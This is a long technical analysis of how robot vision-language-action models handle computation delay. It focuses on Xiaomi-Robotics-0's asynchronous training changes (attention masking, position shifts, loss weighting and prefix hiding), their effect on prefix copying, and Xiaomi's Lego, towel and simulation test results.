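That average can include actions that are wrong for the observation that actually occurs. So the prefix model prepares 32 candidate continuations while the robot is still moving. At the switch, a small network takes the newest observation and predicts the mean *μ* and spread *σ* of each number in the original policy's action. The software then scores each candidate *U* by

Σ (*U* − *μ*)² / *σ*²

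and the robot performs the one with the lowest score. Scoring is much faster than generating. On an RTX 4090, preparing the 32 candidates took 90.8 milliseconds and choosing among them took 12.

The score uses an average, and averaging was dangerous for the gripper that could pass over or under a bar. Here the software can only choose from the candidates, so it can't create a path through the bar. But if one candidate led into the bar, that candidate could get the best score.

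### How well the remedy worked

The tests used SmolVLA in two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. On LIBERO's 40 tasks, the full method succeeded as often on average as the original policy, even though the original could wait for each computation. On three harder tasks from RoboMimic, it retained about 80% of the original's success rate, some 30 percentage points more than earlier asynchronous methods did.

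Zoellner and colleagues also measured how much of the original policy's range of actions each method could produce. At one moment in a tool-hanging task, training-time RTC covered 14%. Their model covered about 85%, as much as a second set of samples from the original policy. Its coverage was lower in situations that the original policy reached on its own but the demonstrations did not include. In those situations on one RoboMimic task, coverage fell almost to zero at long delays.

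A wider range of candidates didn't always help. On RoboMimic, choosing among 32 candidates raised the success rate by 17.2 percentage points with the new model but only 3.0 with the original RTC, whose candidates were nearly all alike. On LIBERO, choosing among 32 candidates raised RTC's success rate by 13.1 points, and every method reached about the same success rate. Using the newest observation mattered much more on LIBERO than changing the training target.

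These results may not carry over to Xiaomi's robot. All the tests were in simulation, with delays of 5 to 20 control steps, while Xiaomi's delay is three. The small scoring network also relies on features that the original VLA computes from the newest picture. SmolVLA is small enough to compute them quickly. In π0, processing the images and language accounts for about three quarters of the calculated running time. If the share is the same in Xiaomi's model, this processing alone would take about 60 milliseconds, or nearly two control steps.

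### Which explanation fits, and what would help

In both explanations, the prefix carries information about the next action, and a model trained with it persists longer than the original policy would. The explanations differ on whether better training would help. If the model is taking a shortcut, it has failed to learn something the images show, and more examples of people changing course should reduce the problem. Under Proposition 1, more examples of the same behaviour would make no difference, because the demonstrators did persist.

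Moving to the bin after missing the bottle looks like a shortcut, since people don't normally carry an empty gripper there. The repeated towel flinging in Xiaomi's example is harder to classify, because a person whose first fling fails may well try again.

A developer can discourage a shortcut by making the prefix harder to use (for example, by hiding it from the later actions in the chunk) or by giving more weight to the examples in which copying fails. Hiding the prefix should also reduce the difference that Zoellner and colleagues describe, because the later actions would have less information about the demonstrator's history. Hiding the prefix can't help the first few actions after it, because they need it to continue the motion smoothly.

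Learning from the original policy removes the demonstrators' persistence from the training target, but it doesn't stop the model from copying. In the 95 examples where the gripper keeps rising, the original policy would normally keep raising it, so a model could get them right by continuing the prefix.

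## Xiaomi's four changes to training

Xiaomi tries to prevent this copying by making four changes when it adapts the finished model to a particular robot. It shifts the position numbers of the new actions, limits which earlier actions each new one can see, gives more weight to examples that the model predicts badly, and hides parts of the prefix at random. Only the project page, not the February report, mentions the random hiding.

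### A gap in the numbering

Attention compares tokens by their contents and would otherwise ignore their order, so developers also give each token a position number. Xiaomi's DiT uses a common scheme called rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *LM-Infinite*). The match between a query and a key then depends on their contents and on the distance between the two tokens, but not on where in the sequence they are.

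Suppose one pair rotates by 0.1 radians per position, and the query and key have the same direction before the rotation. The match is then cos 0.1, or 0.995, for neighbouring tokens and cos 1.1, or 0.45, for tokens 11 positions apart. A real network has many such pairs rotating at different speeds, so it can learn to treat each distance differently.

According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, Xiaomi adds 10 to the position of every noisy action. With a prefix of three, the committed actions keep positions 0, 1 and 2, and the 27 noisy actions move from positions 3–29 to 13–39. This numbering leaves out the sink and state tokens. The last committed action and the first noisy one are then 11 positions apart instead of one, while the distances among the noisy actions stay the same.

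The network needs a mark like this because a noisy action can look like a clean one. During training, *τ* goes up to 0.999. At that value, if the recorded action is 0.6 and the noise is −1.4, the mixture is 0.598, which could also be a committed action. The network must continue smoothly from a committed action but can still change a noisy one.

Training-time RTC already uses flow times to mark the prefix. Xiaomi's report doesn't state whether its DiT receives a separate flow time for each action, so the gap in the numbering could be the only thing that marks the prefix, or it could be an addition to the flow times. The report also doesn't explain why Xiaomi chose 10.

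The shift lets the network learn separate rules for the two kinds of action. For example, it can learn to match the speed of the committed actions without assuming that the motion will continue in the same way. The shift can't prevent copying by itself, because making the prefix easier to identify also makes it easier to copy.

### Which actions see the prefix

Before this stage, each action token can attend to all the actions before it in the chunk. Xiaomi replaces this causal mask with a Λ-shaped attention mask, which lets a new action attend directly only to the actions of the previous *w* steps. It can still attend to the images, the instruction, the sink token and the robot's state.

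Xiaomi's report doesn't give a value for *w*. With a prefix of three actions and an assumed *w* of 3, the mask works like this:

| New action | Committed actions it sees | Earlier new actions it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | none |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | none | 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | none | 4, 5, 6 |
| 29 | none | 26, 27, 28 |

Under the causal mask, all 27 new actions could attend to all three committed ones, but here only actions 3, 4 and 5 can attend to any of them. These three can continue the old motion smoothly, while the other 24 have to get more of their information from elsewhere.

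Xiaomi's report describes this as forcing the later actions to attend to other signals, such as the images and the instruction, but the mask doesn't determine where the attention goes. Suppose action 6 had given the prefix a weight of 0.4, the images and instruction together 0.3, and everything else 0.3. Without the prefix, the two remaining weights would rise to 0.5 each if nothing else changed. Training could then shift weight to the images, but also to the neighbouring actions or to the sink token, which is there to absorb unneeded weight.

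The mask also makes the shifted position numbers more useful. Under the causal mask, an action at a distance of 11 from a new action could be either committed or new. If *w* is at most 10, new actions can attend to each other only at distances of 1 to 10 and to committed actions only at 11 or more, so the distance alone distinguishes the two kinds.

### How wide the window should be

A very small *w* would make smooth motion harder. If the actions are target heights and the prefix is 10.2, 10.4 and 10.6 centimetres, a new action that attends only to the last height has no direct information about whether the gripper is rising or falling. Calculating the speed takes at least two heights, and calculating a change in speed takes at least three.

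A larger *w* would let more of the chunk depend directly on the prefix. With a *w* of 10, actions 3 to 12 could do so. In the earlier example, the robot starts a computation every 15 steps and performs actions 3 to 17 of each chunk, so two thirds of the actions it performs could depend directly on the prefix. With a *w* of 29, the mask would have no effect.

The mask's importance also depends on how often the robot starts a new computation. If it did so every three steps, the shortest interval possible on its hardware, it would perform only actions 3, 4 and 5 of each chunk. With a *w* of 3, all of these have access to the prefix, and the robot would discard every action from which the mask hides it. The mask could then help only indirectly, because all the actions share the same network and training the later ones to use the images might improve the early ones too. Such a short interval would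 let the robot respond sooner to a new image, but the robot would perform only the actions most exposed to copying.

Xiaomi hasn't published the interval either, so readers can't calculate what share of the robot's motion the mask affects.

### A mask from language models

The mask comes from research on long texts, where it solves a different problem. Language models are trained on texts of limited length, such as 4,000 tokens, and fail when a text grows much longer. Restricting each token's attention to the most recent part of the text does not prevent this failure, even though no token then attends to more tokens than it did in training.

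*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured how much worse a language model predicts text when it can no longer see the first few tokens. The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it could see only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it could see the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

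The first four tokens helped regardless of their meaning. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, the perplexity was still only 5.60. Their explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the network learns to put the surplus on the first tokens, which every later token can see. The researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

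They also trained small models with an extra token at the start to serve as the sink. These models needed only that one sink token, whereas ordinary models needed several. But they came to depend on it, and when the researchers removed it, perplexity rose from 18 to 1,235. Xiaomi's DiT is also trained with a sink token from the start, so a mask that hid it could do serious damage.

Han and colleagues reached a similar design, which they called a Λ-shaped mask. If each row of a grid represents a token and each column a token it might attend to, the allowed squares form two lines, one down the left edge for the first tokens and one along the diagonal for the most recent ones. The mask, combined with a limit on the distances used in the position encoding, reduced Llama-2's perplexity on 8,000-token texts from about 8,500 to 3.3 without further training.

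Xiaomi hides the prefix from the later actions so that they rely on it less. Its DiT has only 32 tokens of its own, so length is not a problem and the time saved is negligible. In a language model, hiding the middle of the text is a drawback, so Han and colleagues offer an option that brings back the five best-matching tokens from the middle for tasks in which the answer may be there.

Xiaomi also trains the DiT with the new mask, so the network can adapt to it. The mask's success in language models is therefore weak evidence of how well it works here. It shows that a transformer can work with such a narrow view if the sink stays visible, but it doesn't show that this makes a robot more reactive.

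### The path that stays open

The later actions can receive information from the prefix indirectly. Xiaomi's report says they "cannot attend" to the prefix, which is true only of direct attention. In the first of the DiT's 16 layers, action 5 attends to action 2, which is in the prefix, so the token for action 5 can then contain information from the prefix. In the second layer, action 6 attends to action 5 and can receive that information.

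Developers of language models rely on this effect. *Mistral 7B* (2023), which introduced the language model of the same name, notes that tokens outside the window still influence the next word. Each layer can carry information forward by one window of *w* tokens, so *k* layers can carry it *k* · *w* tokens. The model has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, so its theoretical reach is about 131,000 tokens. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) uses the same formula.

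With a prefix of three, information from action 2 can reach action 2 + *k* · *w* after *k* layers. Xiaomi's model has 16 layers and a *w* of 3, so the information can travel 48 actions, well beyond the end of the chunk. The table shows how many layers the information needs for different windows. Action 17 is the last one the robot performs if it starts a computation every 15 steps.

| Window *w* | New actions that see the prefix directly | Layers needed to reach action 17 | Layers needed to reach action 29 |
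|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 to 12 | 2 | 3 |

Even with the narrowest possible window, information from the prefix could reach every action that the robot performs in this schedule. It could not reach the end of the chunk in a single pass through the DiT, but later passes could carry it further. If the first of the five flow-matching steps changes action 18 in a way that depends on the prefix, the second step can carry that influence to the actions after it.

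All of this is inferred from the architecture rather than measured. The layers provide a path for information, but only experiments can show whether a trained network uses it and how much information gets through. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), which studies how language models with sliding windows retain information, makes the same distinction.

Information from distant tokens is likely to be lost as it passes through the layers. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is on the order of one window, however many layers the network has. Each layer mixes information from many tokens, which dilutes each token's contribution. Each layer also adds its result to what the token already contains, so the token's own content tends to dominate, and the influence of distant tokens falls off exponentially.

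If each step of the relay passes on a tenth of the information, action 5, which sees the prefix directly, gets 10% of it, action 6 gets 1%, and action 29, nine steps along the relay, gets a billionth. If each step passes on nine tenths, action 29 still gets 39%. A trained network can learn to give a useful neighbour a lot of weight, and training could encourage this because copying reduces the error in most training examples.

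Distances in a robot's chunk are also much shorter than in a text. Action 6 is only two relay steps from the prefix and action 9 only three, so the dilution argument is weakest for the actions the robot performs soonest.

Information from the prefix can be relayed to the later actions only through other action tokens. The sink and state tokens can't relay it because they come before the prefix in the sequence, and a token in a causal network can't use information from tokens after it. The image and instruction tokens can't either, because Qwen3-VL processes them without the prefix. If these tokens had access to the prefix, the later actions could get information from it through them, and the mask would achieve very little.

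Some information about the prefix also has to reach action 6 through the actions in between. If the prefix takes the gripper over the bar, actions 3 to 5 will go over it, and action 6 has to follow them. A mask that removed all information about the prefix from action 6 would move the break between chunks three steps later. But passing information along this way can also let the model keep repeating the last motion, since each action can copy the one before it.

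The mask makes copying harder but can't rule it out. A simple experiment could show how much the prefix still affects later actions. It would keep the images and random noise the same, change only the prefix, and measure how far actions 6 to 29 move under each mask. Allshire and colleagues compared chunks with and without a prefix in this way when their robot missed a bottle. Xiaomi reports no such comparison.

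### More weight on the examples the model gets wrong

The next change gives more weight in training to examples where the model's current prediction is far from the recording, as it would be in the five of the 100 earlier examples that a model can't get right by continuing the prefix. Xiaomi adds this weight only when the prefix contains at least one action, since otherwise the model has nothing to copy.

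Xiaomi measures the difference with the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and recorded numbers. It doesn't give a formula for turning this error into a weight, or say how it obtains the predicted actions during training. The method that takes the least compute would be to use the original RTC's estimate of the finished chunk, which assumes that the velocity stays the same.

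In the earlier flow matching example, the recorded action was 0.6, the mixture was −0.9 and *τ* was 0.25, and the network output a velocity of 1.7. The estimated action is therefore −0.9 + (1 − 0.25) · 1.7 = 0.375, which gives an L1 error of 0.225. If Xiaomi uses this estimate, the same velocity error produces a smaller L1 error as *τ* approaches 1, because it is multiplied by 1 − *τ*. The weighting would then emphasise the noisiest mixtures, where the new actions contain the least information about the right motion and the network depends most on the images or the prefix.

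Suppose the model has an error of 0.1 on each of the 95 ordinary examples and 0.5 on each of the other five, and *τ* is 0, so the errors in the action and the velocity are equal. The ordinary loss is the squared error, which adds up to 0.95 for the 95 examples and 1.25 for the five. If Xiaomi multiplied each loss by the L1 error, the sums would be 0.095 and 0.625, and the five examples' share of the total loss would rise from 57% to 87%.

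This helps if the images show why the demonstrator changed course. But a large error can have other causes. The demonstrator may have made a mistake, and training would then give that mistake more weight. Or there may be two good routes, such as under and over the bar, and the error is large because the model predicted one and the demonstrator took the other.

The weighting can also change how often the model chooses each action. In the example of the stuck jar lid, people followed a twist with another twist 90% of the time and with a tap otherwise. Let +1 stand for a twist and −1 for a tap. When *τ* is 0, an ordinary model minimizes its loss by aiming for the average, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the weight is proportional to the error, the best aim *m* is the point at which the two weighted pulls balance:

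0.9 · (1 − *m*)² = 0.1 · (1 + *m*)²

The solution is *m* = 0.5, the average of a mixture of 75% twists and 25% taps. If the finished actions followed these proportions, the chance of five more twists in a row would fall from 59% to 24%. (The actual proportions also depend on the later flow-matching steps and on Xiaomi's formula.) The robot would get out of a loop sooner because rare actions would become more common, whether or not the situation called for them, and not because it had learned to recognize that the lid was stuck.

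Xiaomi's two descriptions of the weighting differ slightly. The report applies it to "samples with larger deviations", which suggests one weight for a whole chunk, while the project page describes higher weights for individual actions. Weighting each action separately would probably give more weight to later actions, because they are harder to predict than those right after the prefix.

### Hiding parts of the prefix

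The project page also describes a change that makes the prefix less informative. During training, Xiaomi randomly hides some of the committed actions but always keeps the last few visible. The model needs these for a smooth transition because they show where the arm is and how fast it is moving. The older actions mainly show what the demonstrator was doing before that, and hiding some of them gives the model less opportunity to base its prediction on a longer pattern.

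Suppose the prefix has six actions, numbered 0 to 5. Actions 4 and 5 are always visible to the model, but any of the others may be hidden. In one training example, actions 1, 4 and 5 might be visible, and in the next, only 4 and 5.

This can block information that the Λ-shaped mask lets through indirectly. Under that mask, with a *w* of 3, the first new action can't see actions 0, 1 and 2 directly, but actions 3 to 5 may have picked up information from them and can pass it on. If the software removes the hidden actions from the input or blocks all attention to them, the other actions can't pick up any information from them. The protection covers only the actions that happen to be hidden, and the model can always copy the last few.

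A prefix of three actions is enough to cover Xiaomi's 80 milliseconds. If "few" means two, only action 0 in that prefix can be hidden. If it means three, none can, and the change affects only the longer prefixes that Xiaomi uses in training. The project page doesn't give this number or the probability of hiding an action, or say whether the robot also runs with a partly hidden prefix.

The page dates from February, and Xiaomi updated it on 27 April. The random hiding may have been part of the method from the start but left out of the report, or Xiaomi may have added it later. So it isn't clear whether Xiaomi used it to train the robot in the Lego and towel tests.

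### Where the missing settings might be

Xiaomi's downloadable models don't settle these questions. One is the general pre-trained model, which comes from a stage of training before all four changes. The rest are for simulated tests, and a simulator can pause while the model computes. The two versions for SimplerEnv, one of these tests, can't have used the method as described, because their chunks have only four actions and Xiaomi's prefixes can have six.

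The training code from April should contain the window, the weighting formula and the rules for hiding actions, since Xiaomi describes it as the complete pipeline for adapting the model. Its values may still differ from those used for the February results, because Xiaomi demonstrated the code on the earbud task.

### What the successor kept

When Xiaomi adapted Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to four new tasks (packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box), it used the asynchronous training method from the first model's report. Xiaomi doesn't say which of the four changes this included. The February report covers the position shift, the mask and the weighting, so these are the most likely to have been kept, but it is uncertain whether the random hiding was. The older model that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was compared with also used asynchronous training, so the comparison doesn't show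 what the method contributed.

The DiT in Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has as many layers as its vision-language model, 36 in the 5-billion-parameter version. If Xiaomi-Robotics-1 kept the mask with a *w* of 3, information could travel up to 108 actions in a single pass, more than twice as far as in the first model.

In the successor, the vision-language model keeps predicting actions throughout training because this makes the DiT learn faster. When Xiaomi gave the DiT access to the tokens for these predictions, performance got worse. Xiaomi suspects that the DiT was copying here too, taking the predicted actions instead of working out its own from the images and the instruction. Xiaomi therefore hides these tokens from the DiT.

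This barrier is stricter than the Λ-shaped mask. The DiT can't attend to the action tokens directly, and it can't get their contents through the image and instruction tokens, which come earlier in the vision-language model's sequence and can't attend to anything after them. Xiaomi can block this path completely because the DiT doesn't need the vision-language model's action predictions. It does need the prefix, at least for the first few actions of every chunk.

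## What the tests on real robots show

Xiaomi tested its training changes in February 2026 on two tasks, taking Lego structures apart and folding towels. The full method was the fastest on both. It folded about 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about 1.0 for three other systems. It was probably faster than plain training-time RTC because it got stuck less often. Each system folded towels for only an hour, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

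### One robot, four systems

The robot has two arms with six joints each. A camera on each wrist provides a close-up view, and a third camera covers the whole workspace. Operators steered the robot by remote control to record 338 hours of Lego work and 400 hours of towel folding. By contrast, *χ0* (2026), a study of robots that flatten, fold and hang clothes, used 20 hours of demonstrations.

Xiaomi compared four systems:

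| System | Network | Final training | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence's VLA | Physical Intelligence's published procedure | synchronous |
| Synchronous version | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | ordinary chunks | synchronous |
| Training-time RTC version | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | chunks with a prefix | asynchronous |
| Full method | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | chunks with a prefix, plus Xiaomi's changes | asynchronous |

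The last two rows are the best test of Xiaomi's changes, because both robots keep moving while the model computes. The synchronous version was trained differently from the full method and also pauses during computation. Xiaomi could have separated these effects by running the full method's model synchronously, but its report includes no such test.

The comparison with π0.5 is weak evidence about the effect of delay. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, the pre-training data for Xiaomi's model already included the Lego and towel recordings. If the recordings contain 30 steps per second, they make up about 80 million of the 200 million robot steps in that data. π0.5 learned from them only during the final training. Xiaomi also ran π0.5 synchronously, although the original RTC would have let it run asynchronously without retraining.

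### Lego: faster, but slightly less reliable

In the Lego task, the robot pulls a structure apart and puts each brick into the bin for its colour. Xiaomi used structures of 5, 10 and 20 bricks, with three designs of each size and three trials per design, for a total of 27 trials. Three more trials each had 34 bricks on the table, some loose and some in groups of two or three. Each system had to sort 417 bricks across the 30 trials.

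All four systems sorted a similar share of the bricks correctly, with the two synchronous ones slightly ahead. The full method had the highest throughput (correctly sorted bricks divided by total time), beating the training-time RTC version. Xiaomi's synchronous version had higher throughput than π0.5.

Xiaomi blames the imprecise grasps described earlier, which can send bricks flying out of the workspace. It gives no count of ejected bricks.

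The difference in success could also be chance. If each system sorted around 90% of its bricks, two equally good systems could easily differ by up to four percentage points. The actual margin for chance is wider, because one bad grasp can spoil several bricks in the same trial. However, both synchronous systems did better than both asynchronous ones, which would happen one time in six if all four were equally good.

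Xiaomi's changes were meant to make the robot more reactive. With them, its success rate was still slightly below the synchronous version's, so they may have restored only part of the lost precision.

Throughput also understates the loss from ejected bricks. Suppose a robot needs 15 seconds to free a brick and another 15 to carry it to its bin. It sorts 20 bricks in 10 minutes, or 2.0 a minute. If two bricks fly away as they come free, it sorts the other 18 in 9.5 minutes, or 1.9 a minute. It loses 10% of the bricks but only 5% of its throughput, because it spends no time carrying the missing ones. The synchronous version might therefore be better for a job in which every brick matters.

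### Towels: about 72 against 60

In the towel task, the robot takes a towel from a tray, flattens it, folds it in half twice and puts it in a stacking area to one side. Towels are harder to handle than bricks in that they change shape, and a fold can hide the corner the robot needs to grasp.

Xiaomi used six different towels and tested each system in two continuous 30-minute runs. Attempts longer than two minutes counted as failures. The full method folded 1.2 towels a minute, and the other three systems each folded about 1.0.

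Surprisingly, the training-time RTC version folded towels no faster than the synchronous one, even though it never had to stop and wait for the model.

The size of this advantage depends on T_e, which Xiaomi hasn't published. With the T_e of 15 assumed earlier, a synchronous robot would spend 8.3 minutes of every hour waiting, so removing the pauses could make the motion at most 16% faster.

| System | Minutes not spent waiting | Towels folded | Seconds per towel, without waiting |
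|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous version | 51.7 | about 60 | 52 |
| Training-time RTC version | 60 | about 60 | 60 |
| Full method | 60 | about 72 | 50 |

The training-time RTC version had 8.3 extra minutes to move but did not fold more towels. Four attempts that reached the two-minute limit would account for nearly all of that time.

The full method needed about as much motion per towel as the synchronous version, so its lead over that version could come almost entirely from removing the pauses. Training-time RTC also removed the pauses but, in this reading, did not fold more towels with the time it saved. The full method's lead over training-time RTC must therefore come from wasting less motion.

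A different T_e would change the calculation. If the robot started a computation every 27 steps, the synchronous version would need 55 seconds of motion per towel, and the full method would have to be more efficient than the other two.

### Does the repeated flinging show copying?

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes how the training-time RTC version lost time. The robot flings a towel to flatten it, but this doesn't work if a gripper has accidentally caught several layers. The robot should then let go and grasp the towel again, but it often kept flinging it. Xiaomi suspects that the model was copying its earlier actions, and reports that the full method avoided such loops.

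Simply copying the prefix is unlikely to explain a whole loop of repeated flings. The prefix covers at most 200 milliseconds, and probably only 100 on this robot. If the arms are slowing down at the end of a fling, a model that only continued their motion would let them stop. To fling the towel again, the model has to generate a movement that isn't in the prefix.

The prefix could still cause the loop indirectly. The network may have learned to infer the stage of the task from the last few actions. If the demonstrators often flung a towel several times in a row, a prefix that contains the end of one fling would make the network more likely to produce another, even when the image shows a bad grasp.

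A loop can also arise without a prefix. The model receives only the current images, the instruction and the robot's state, so it has no record of how many attempts the robot has made. If the towel looks the same after each failed fling, the model will tend to output the same action again.

But the synchronous version has the same limitation, and Xiaomi doesn't report that it got stuck in this way, so the prefix is the more likely cause. A count of the loops for each system would be stronger evidence, but the report doesn't include one.

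The success of the full method doesn't answer the question either because, as with the stuck lid, Xiaomi's weighting could end a loop without making the robot better at recognizing a bad grasp.

A direct test would be to stop the robot after a failed fling and generate the next chunk from the same images, once with the prefix and once without it. Allshire and colleagues ran this test after their robot missed a bottle. If Xiaomi's robot grasped the towel again only without the prefix, that would show that the prefix was preventing the new grasp.

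Videos on the project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, show the robot responding to what it sees. It flings a towel with one hand to expose a hidden corner, and when it picks up two towels, it puts one back before folding the other. With Lego, it changes its grasp after a failed attempt. Xiaomi selected these clips, so they show that the robot can do these things but not how often it does.

### How much could be chance?

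The difference between 72 towels and 60 is stronger evidence if the folding was regular. If towels were finished at completely random moments, two equally good systems would differ by at least 12 towels about a third of the time. Folding is more regular than that, and if the time per towel typically varied by 30% from its average, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

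The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a few stuck episodes can account for most of the gap. A robot that gets stuck four times an hour on average will get stuck once or not at all in about 9% of hours. So the training-time RTC version may have had an unlucky hour, or the full method a lucky one. Xiaomi could narrow this down by publishing the time for each towel.

Training also introduces chance, because two networks trained the same way but with different random numbers can differ in how well they fold. Xiaomi reports one result per system and doesn't mention training any of them more than once. Testing the same networks for more hours would not remove this uncertainty.

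Still, the full method had the highest throughput on two very different tasks, and the observed loops plausibly explain its lead on towels. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact figure of 20%.

How people set up and judge trials can also matter. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes stricter rules for a shared set of robot tests. Before each trial, an evaluator lays a transparent image of the intended scene over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score each trial independently under a double-blind protocol, and the organizers publish the videos. Each system gets only ten trials per task, so Xiaomi's tests are not unusually small.

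Xiaomi's report doesn't mention blind scoring. This matters little for Lego, since it's easy to tell whether a brick is in the right bin. Scoring a folded towel takes more judgement, and the report gives a time limit but no standard for how neat the fold must be.

### Which change helped?

Xiaomi tested its changes only together, so the full method's lead could come from the narrower attention mask, the extra weight on badly predicted examples, or a combination. One of the changes could even be harmful if the others made up for it.

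Testing every combination of the three changes in the February report would require eight trained models, but removing one change at a time would require only three models beyond those Xiaomi already had. Each model would need about one hour of towel folding, a modest amount of robot time, but also 80,000 training steps.

By contrast, *χ0*, a project OpenDriveLab presents on its website, tested changes to execution one at a time. The researchers started with synchronous execution, added two kinds of smoothing and then RTC, and measured success and throughput at each stage. In their work on recovery, they also counted how often the robot retried after a failure. A similar count would have been ideal for Xiaomi's towel test because it would directly measure the repeated flinging.

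Two other comparisons are missing from Xiaomi's tests. One is the naive asynchronous method, which might have done reasonably well with a delay of only three steps. The other is the full method with a longer delay, which would show whether the changes become more or less useful with a longer prefix.

Xiaomi also describes the motion as smooth but gives no measurement of smoothness. A common one is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For four successive positions, it is proportional to

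*p*₄ − 3*p*₃ + 3*p*₂ − *p*₁

A gripper that rises steadily through 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.8 centimetres has a jerk of zero. If the last position is 9.2 instead, as in the example of the naive switch, the jerk is −1.6. Xiaomi could calculate jerk from the positions recorded during its trials.

Throughput can't replace a measurement of smoothness, because a robot can finish a task despite jerky motion. Measuring smoothness is especially relevant here because hiding the prefix from later actions could make the robot more reactive but its motion less smooth. Xiaomi's results show that any loss of smoothness didn't outweigh the benefit in these two tasks, but they don't show how large any loss was.

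### Why the simulation scores say little about delay

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also achieved very high scores in three widely used sets of simulated tasks:

| Test | What the robot has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | various tasks with one arm | 98.7% success |
| CALVIN, familiar environment | five instructions in a row | 4.80 completed on average |
| CALVIN, new environment | five instructions in a row | 4.75 completed on average |
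| SimplerEnv, Google robot, realistic appearance | four tasks | 85.5% success |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied appearance | four tasks | 74.7% success |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | four tasks | 79.2% success |

These results beat the other models in Xiaomi's comparison, sometimes narrowly. On LIBERO, the next best model scored 98.2%.

In an ordinary simulator, the model's computing time has no effect on the task. The simulated world pauses until the program receives the model's next actions. A model that takes 80 milliseconds would get the same score as one that takes 80 seconds if they chose the same actions.

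Xiaomi used the standard procedures for the simulated benchmarks and mentions no added delay. The model produced chunks of ten actions in LIBERO and CALVIN and four in SimplerEnv, compared with 30 on the real robot. The report doesn't state whether the LIBERO and CALVIN versions were trained for synchronous or asynchronous inference. The scores are therefore evidence of how well the model chooses actions when computation time doesn't matter, not of how well it performs under delay.

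Researchers can test the effects of delay in a simulator if they add the delay to it. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) tested asynchronous versions of two VLAs this way on LIBERO, and Agouzoul and Zoellner and colleagues also used simulated delays. Xiaomi could have compared its full method with training-time RTC this way, over thousands of trials and many different delays.

High scores on these tests don't guarantee high scores elsewhere, either. *RoboDojo* includes 42 harder simulated tasks, with 50 trials each. In results Xiaomi published in July, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in 4.18% of trials and π0.5 in 6.91%. π0.5 did better in all five categories, including precision and long tasks. On LIBERO, Xiaomi's model had scored higher, with 98.7% to π0.5's 96.9%.

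### Later tests with less data

The February tests used hundreds of hours of recordings for each task. In July, Xiaomi tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with far less data, comparing it with its successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and with π0.5. Each model had ten trials on each of four new tasks.

With 36 hours of recordings for all four tasks together, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 never loaded the laundry successfully. π0.5 succeeded in four of ten trials and the successor in eight. Since both Xiaomi models used the asynchronous training method, that method alone can't explain the failure. The successor's much larger pre-training more likely explains the difference between the two Xiaomi models. With 144 hours in total, all three models packed the box in every trial.

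The earbud demonstration in April also used little data, 20 hours of recordings. The robot put three sets of earbuds into their cases in a row without a failure. It had to tell the left earbud from the right and line each one up with a small slot. If the robot was running asynchronously, which is what the released training method is designed for, the demonstration shows it can be precise despite the delay.

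*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* gives no success rate for the earbuds and doesn't state how many attempts came before the three successes. Three successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeded with only 37% of sets would still get three in a row about one time in 20, and one that succeeded with 80% would do so about half the time.

Outsiders could run a larger test with the released code, but the Lego, towel and earbud recordings were not on Xiaomi Robotics' Hugging Face page, which listed no public datasets.

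## Other answers to the delay, and how they compare

Xiaomi's method joins each chunk to the last, but the robot still plans from an old picture and can't correct an action once it has committed to it. Other groups' methods address these two faults directly. Some predict the situation in which the new chunk will start, some correct each action just before the robot performs it, and some make the first new actions available sooner.

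### Planning from where the robot will be

In the example with the bar, the gripper is at 10.0 centimetres when the robot takes its picture and at 10.6 when the new chunk takes over. The committed actions determine the second height in advance, so VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, gives the model 10.6 as the robot's current state, together with the picture taken at 10.0. If the actions are target positions, the estimate is the last committed target. If they are movements, the software adds them to the starting height (10.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2). The model plans from the estimated height, so the robot starts the new chunk at its first action instead of skipping the first three.

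A chunk that goes under the bar would now begin at 10.4 centimetres instead of 9.2, which shrinks the drop at the switch from 1.4 centimetres to 0.2. But the gripper would still reverse direction abruptly, because the model can't infer the gripper's speed from one height as it can from the three in Xiaomi's prefix. With only one height, VLASH probably also gives the model less to copy.

Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs make little use of the robot's state, so the model has to learn to use the predicted state. In training, they combine one picture with several later states. For example, a picture taken with the gripper at 10.0 centimetres might appear with heights of 10.0, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.6 centimetres, each followed by what the demonstrator did from there. Because the picture is the same each time, the model has to use the height to predict the right motion.

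VLASH adds no computing time on the robot. On LIBERO's simulated tasks, π0.5 with VLASH succeeded 97.1% of the time at a delay of two steps and 94.6% at three, compared with 96.8% without delay. On a real robot, it returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves from a human player. Synchronous execution, the naive method and the original RTC returned none. (For all four methods, Tang and colleagues merged pairs of actions so that the arm moved twice as fast.)

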